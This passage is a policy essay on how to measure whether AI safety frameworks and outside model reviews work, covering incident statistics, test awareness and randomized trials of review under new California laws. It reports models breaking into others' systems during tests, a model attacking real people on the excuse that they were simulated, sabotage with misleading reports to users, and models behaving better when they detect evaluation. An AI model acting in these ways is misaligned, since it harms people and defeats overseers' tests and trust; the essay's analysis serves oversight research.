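Nobody has measured the effect of AI frameworks, and the usual methods would not work well. Comparing adopters with other companies would probably make frameworks look harmful. Anthropic scored highest for its framework and OpenAI for disclosing how it kept its White House promises, yet their models were behind the worst incidents of the summer. The most likely reason is that these two companies build some of the most capable models, let them act on their own for longer, and test them harder. A small developer with no framework and a weaker model would have a cleaner record. Comparing the years before and after a company adopted its framework has the same problem, because the models became more capable throughout.

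Incident counts also depend on who looks and how hard. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of a model getting into somebody else's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some records, and that staff found a fourth case, from January, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. In all four, an outside firm had built the test, connected it to the internet by mistake, and told the model it was in a simulation.

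Anthropic deserves credit for its wider search, but the search makes its record look worse than that of a developer that never searched. A law that penalised companies for the number of incidents they reported would discourage such searches.

### Thirty releases without an incident

A developer might reasonably argue that no comparison is needed if its record is clean. Suppose it releases 30 models under its framework and none causes a serious incident. If each release has the same chance p of causing one, and the releases are independent, the chance of a clean record after n releases is

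(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that any one release is not clean, is 10%, the chance of 30 clean releases is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If p is 5%, the chance of a clean record is about 21%.

Statisticians usually treat a rate as too high to be plausible if it would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time. To find the limit, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides:

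n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 30 clean releases put the upper limit on the true rate at 3/30, or about 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). The true rate may be lower, but 30 releases are too few to rule out a rate of about 10%. The developer would need about 300 clean releases to bring the limit down to 1%.

In the AISI exercise, for example, the other five models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. The upper limit on the rate of such actions is about 7% for the five together, but about 28% for one model with nine clean runs, which is higher than the 21% observed for Mythos 5. So the exercise gives good reason to worry about Mythos 5, but it is weak evidence that any one of the other models can be trusted.

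The calculation also assumes that the developer finds every incident. If it finds only a share d of them, the limit rises to about 3/(n × d). Anthropic's first search found three of the four cases it now knows of. At that rate of detection, the limit after 30 releases with no known incidents would be about 13%. The releases are also unlikely to be independent, because one developer's models share training methods and often flaws, so we may learn little more from 30 releases than from five. Even a 1% chance per release would be far too high for the disasters that frameworks exist to prevent.

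### Models that recognise a test

Companies can behave differently because somebody is studying them, as in the Hawthorne effect. An AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being evaluated, an ability called test awareness. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that let its cars detect emissions tests, but a model can develop this ability in training without anyone intending it.

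In 2025, models could already tell tests from real use fairly well. Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models about 1,000 prompts and conversations from both sources and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

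Evaluators have tried to build tests that models can't recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use, though it still lists test awareness as a limitation. UK AISI gave the same warning in other work on Anthropic's models. That work also found that when Claude Mythos Preview carried on with sabotage it had considered in its reasoning, what it told the user differed from that reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two older Claude models. An evaluator who read only what the model told the user would have missed much of this behaviour.

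An example shows why awareness makes trends hard to read. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it thinks it is in a test and in 10% when it thinks the situation is real. If it sees through 80% of the tests, evaluators will measure

(0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 2.8%

If the next model is just as badly behaved but recognises 95% of the tests as tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. Evaluators will report that misbehaviour has nearly halved, and the company may credit its framework, even though the only change is that the model has become better at spotting tests.

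Something like this may have happened in the follow-up to the July exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or greater test awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both could have contributed.

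Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous in a test than it is, because a model that believes its victims are imaginary has less reason to hold back. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. In another part of the replay, telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the attack rate. The belief therefore looks more like an excuse than a cause, and the paper recommends that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. This recommendation is sensible because the model was wrong about that in July.

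Test awareness is a particular problem for frameworks because their thresholds and safeguards rely on test results. Assigning frameworks to companies at random would not remove it, because companies in both groups would still be testing models that might recognise the tests.

### What frameworks were meant to show

Defenders of frameworks can reply that these expectations are too high. Nobody knew at first whether a developer could define dangerous abilities in advance, test for them and build safeguards in time, and companies wrote the first frameworks to find out.

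The record is good evidence about whether safeguards are feasible. Anthropic reports that its level 3 safeguards proved feasible and that some other companies have built similar filters for dangerous questions about biology. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that when one company commits to a measure, it becomes harder for others to call it impractical. As in the nuclear pilot, showing that a measure is feasible doesn't require a control group.

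Regulators can also learn from Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous thresholds and slow laboratory studies, and from its decision to rewrite the policy openly. The company could have kept the old policy by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

Feasibility is a limited defence. A company a tenth of Anthropic's size may not be able to afford a safeguard that Anthropic can, and a company that can use a safeguard may still not use it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring software it already had would have caught the Hugging Face hack in time. It was running that kind of software on much of its training and on most of its staff's use of coding models, but not on the tests where the incident began.

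The hack produced one new piece of evidence on whether a leading developer can pause. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it thought a company that stopped alone would fall behind. After the hack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, moved staff to security work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind, at what it called significant cost. It had still released new models by mid-September. Because the pause was partial and followed a public embarrassment, it doesn't show that a developer would stop because a test result had crossed a threshold. But it does weaken the argument that a leading developer can't stop at all.

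## How AI safety rules could be tested with few companies

Nobody has compared AI developers under a safety rule with similar developers outside it, partly because there are so few developers. Six companies signed the White House agreement in September 2026, and about a dozen have published a framework. A regulator can still choose at random which companies a rule covers, but it will learn less from so few companies than the researchers in Gujarat learned from hundreds of factories.

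### What chance can do with six companies

Suppose a regulator draws lots to put three of six companies under a new rule, and a year later those three have the best safety records. The rule may have worked, or the draw may have picked the three companies that would have done best anyway. The number of ways to choose three companies from six is

(6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

Only one of those 20 draws picks the three best companies, so if the rule had no effect, the regulator would get this result 5% of the time. This 5% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable to the rule if the rule did nothing. It differs from the probability that the rule is useless, which also depends on how likely the rule was to work in the first place.

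Researchers usually want a p-value of 5% or less before they dismiss chance as an explanation. With six companies, only a perfect result meets that threshold. If the companies under the rule have the best, second-best and fourth-best records, two of the 20 draws would look at least that good, so the p-value is 10%. If the regulator also wants to test whether the rule does harm, even a perfect result has a p-value of 10%, because the opposite extreme counts too.

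Twelve companies can be randomly split into two groups of six in 924 ways, so the p-value could be as low as 0.1%. But the companies with safety frameworks differ greatly in size and in how capable their models are, and these differences would hide most effects. With six companies in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about one and a half standard deviations or larger. Independent auditing in Gujarat cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take more than 500 companies.

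### Drawing lots among releases

A regulator can learn more from the same companies by randomly choosing which of their models a rule applies to. If five companies release two models each, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten.

| What the regulator draws | Possible draws | Lowest possible p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 companies | 6 | 17% |
| 3 of 6 companies | 20 | 5% |
| 6 of 12 companies | 924 | 0.1% |
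| 5 of 10 releases | 252 | 0.4% |
| 2 of 4 releases at each of 3 companies | 216 | 0.5% |

Drawing releases separately within each company is usually better, even though it allows far fewer combinations (216 in the last row, against 924 for choosing any six of the same 12 releases). It compares each company with itself, so a careful developer's releases cannot all end up in the same group.

A rule can be applied to some of a company's releases and not others only if it is about individual models, such as a rule on how the company tests them. A rule that protects employees who raise concerns, for example, covers the whole company.

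### A trial of outside review

One rule that suits this approach is deeper review by outsiders. Every release would get the same basic checks, and a random half would also get a longer review by an organisation that the company did not choose. The trial could run like this:

1. The regulator publishes its definition of a release, the outcomes it will count, its method of analysis, and the results that would lead it to make the review compulsory. The definition has to include models that a company uses only internally, since one of those did most of the Hugging Face hack.
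2. The company runs the basic checks on a model and submits its risk report.
3. Only then does the regulator draw lots. If the company knew the result earlier, it could prepare some models more carefully than others.
4. For each model drawn, the regulator picks a reviewer at random from an approved list and pays it from a levy on all the companies. The reviewer gets 30 days with the model and the full report.
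5. The company responds to the findings and releases the model.
6. Three months later, a separate team spends the same number of hours looking for flaws in every model, without knowing which ones had the extra review.

The regulator would count serious flaws, corrections to risk reports, and incidents, and publish the results for every release, including reviews that found nothing.

The regulator needs the separate team because outside reviewers will almost certainly find more flaws than the basic checks just by looking harder, which would not show that the reviewed models ended up safer. Suppose the separate team finds 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 serious flaws in the reviewed models and 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in the others, averages of 2.4 and 5. To get the p-value, the regulator lists all 252 draws and counts those that would have given the reviewed group a total of 12 flaws or fewer. Five would have, so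 the p-value is 5/252, or about 2%.

Outside reviews have already led to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version three weeks later. METR thought several of the report's claims were weak without more analysis, and that the model's ability to recognise tests might have undermined some results. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report, on the risk that its models could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

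In both cases METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this partly on evidence from after the model's release. A reviewer working before release would not have that evidence, so the trial might produce more disagreement than these reviews did. Counting corrections would favour the reviewed group, because only that group would have reviewers suggesting them. A panel that did not know which reports had been reviewed could instead rate how well the evidence in each final version supported its conclusions.

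Incidents are the outcome that matters most, but a trial this small could provide little evidence about them. If three of the ten models caused an incident and all three were in the unreviewed group, the p-value would be 8%. If four did, all in the unreviewed group, it would fall to 2%, but few regulators would want to continue a trial in which four of the ten models were causing serious incidents.

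The trial would not measure the effect of the law as a whole, or of the basic checks, since every model gets them. It would also miss any deterrent effect, because a company that knows it has an even chance of facing an outside reviewer may take more care with every model, which would improve both groups. If the reviews worked, the regulator could not tell whether that was because they were longer or because the company had not picked the reviewer. Separating the two would require a third group, and ten releases are too few for that.

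### Who chooses and pays the reviewer now

In September 2026 California passed two laws that could supply the reviewers. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state AI law.

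| | Must a developer use it? | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who gets the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | No | The developer | The developer, at market rates | No duty to publish |
| AB 1405 | Not under this law | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Anthropic's policy | Only in some cases | Anthropic, if its Trust approves | Not specified | The public, in most cases |

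SB 813 forbids reviewers from accepting payment that depends on their findings (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This removes the most obvious incentive to favor clients, but a reviewer who disappoints a client can still lose the next contract, as Gujarat's auditors could. The bill also requires the working groups that advise on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This co-design need not bias a trial as long as the engineers do not also pick the reviewers or measure the outcomes.

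An earlier draft would have given developers a stronger reason to volunteer. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, though a victim could have tried to rebut this. Developers would also have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, describes it as voluntary and flexible, so the developers that use it are likely to be those that expect to do well.

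AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors cannot assess their own work, and audit firms cannot assign anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the past 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Auditors must list each deficiency they find and any gaps in their access, and keep their records for ten years. A regulator running a trial would need this information, but the report goes to the developer, so the regulator would need a new legal power to collect it routinely.

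Anthropic's terms are more detailed in some ways. The July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the risk report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company's conduct during the review. But Anthropic has to commission a review only when a report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can also ask for a review, had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic calls external review an experiment, but without a comparison group it will be hard to learn whether it makes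 models safer. The company has also promised a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures.

Paying for reviews is difficult. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack. Five reviews at that price would cost $2 million in computing alone. The largest developers could easily pay that through a levy, but a small developer could not pay an equal share, so the levy should rise with revenue.

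### Comparing states and countries

Comparing California with New York, Illinois and the EU would be cheaper than running a trial, but developers usually release the same model in all of these places. If OpenAI improves a model's safeguards because of California's law, New Yorkers benefit too, so the comparison shows no difference.

Comparisons could work better for reporting rules. When an incident falls under two laws, the company has to send two reports, and officials could compare how quickly each arrived and how much it disclosed. The EU's AI Act offers a useful example of how to choose reviewers, because it lets the European Commission evaluate an AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer does not choose the experts.

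### Objections to a trial

The most serious objection is that a trial would leave some models with less protection. This is partly answered by the fact that every model would still get the basic checks, and there are too few good reviewers to examine them all closely anyway. Kay and Migueis suggest a similar approach for banks, in which supervisors keep an appropriate baseline and randomly vary the extra scrutiny, such as how often they examine a bank. They note that societies accept lotteries for jury service, military drafts and medical trials, and argue that random treatment is easier to justify when nobody knows whether a policy works and unequal treatment does little harm.

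The second condition fails for the most dangerous models. If the basic checks suggest that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the regulator should send that model for deeper review without drawing lots. It should also warn every developer if a reviewer finds a flaw that other models may share. The objection therefore stands for the most dangerous models, and the trial could not show how much outside review helps with them.

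Developers will also learn from one another and from their own earlier reviews. In the example above, the unreviewed models had five flaws on average. If that average would have been six without lessons from the reviewed models, the full effect of review is a reduction of 3.6 flaws rather than the measured 2.6. A regulator can't ask companies to ignore what they have learned about safety, so this problem remains. It mostly makes reviews look less effective than they are, so a clear benefit would still be believable, but a finding of no difference would be hard to interpret. Reviews could also look more effective than they are if a company moved its best safety staff to the reviewed models and neglected the rest.

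Secrecy is easier to deal with, because the regulator can publish counts of flaws and corrections without revealing how to exploit the flaws. The greater danger is that companies use secrecy to control the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models. The companies could not veto the final report, but they could withdraw silently partway through and remove confidential information about themselves. METR says that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement about which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. To avoid these problems in a trial, the regulator should announce every model that entered the draw, count it in its original group whatever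 happened later, and guarantee the reviewers' pay.

The regulator also needs the legal power to run the trial. SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to hire a reviewer, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling against the SEC makes it uncertain whether federal agencies can impose experiments. A legislature can solve this by writing the lottery into the law. California could do this in January, when Becerra takes office and plans to act on the state's recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom also wants Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum.

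Lawmakers could keep a comparison group by requiring deep review for a random half of models for two years, while the supply of reviewers grows, and for all models after that. Lawmakers may not have long to do this. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Some companies may prefer that lawmakers wait. BSA, a software industry association, argued that policymakers should establish whether and where independent verification is necessary before they regulate the organisations that do it, and warned against favouring particular methods too early. A trial would help establish whether and where verification is necessary, so BSA's objection is a better argument for running one than for doing nothing.

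Finally, a trial of ten releases might take a year, and by then the tested models could be out of date. But the regulator would be testing a way of reviewing models, which should stay useful for longer than a finding about any one model. It could publish results in stages, as long as it fixed the number of stages in advance. A regulator that checks after every release and stops at the first good p-value will often mistake a chance result for a real effect.

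Pooling three years of results would give 30 releases and could reveal effects of a little under one standard deviation, but only if the reviews stayed much the same. They probably would not, since reviewers will need new tests as models become better at recognising the old ones. A single trial therefore could not settle the matter for long. Once deep review became compulsory, the regulator could keep assigning review lengths at random to find out whether the extra time still helped reviewers find flaws.
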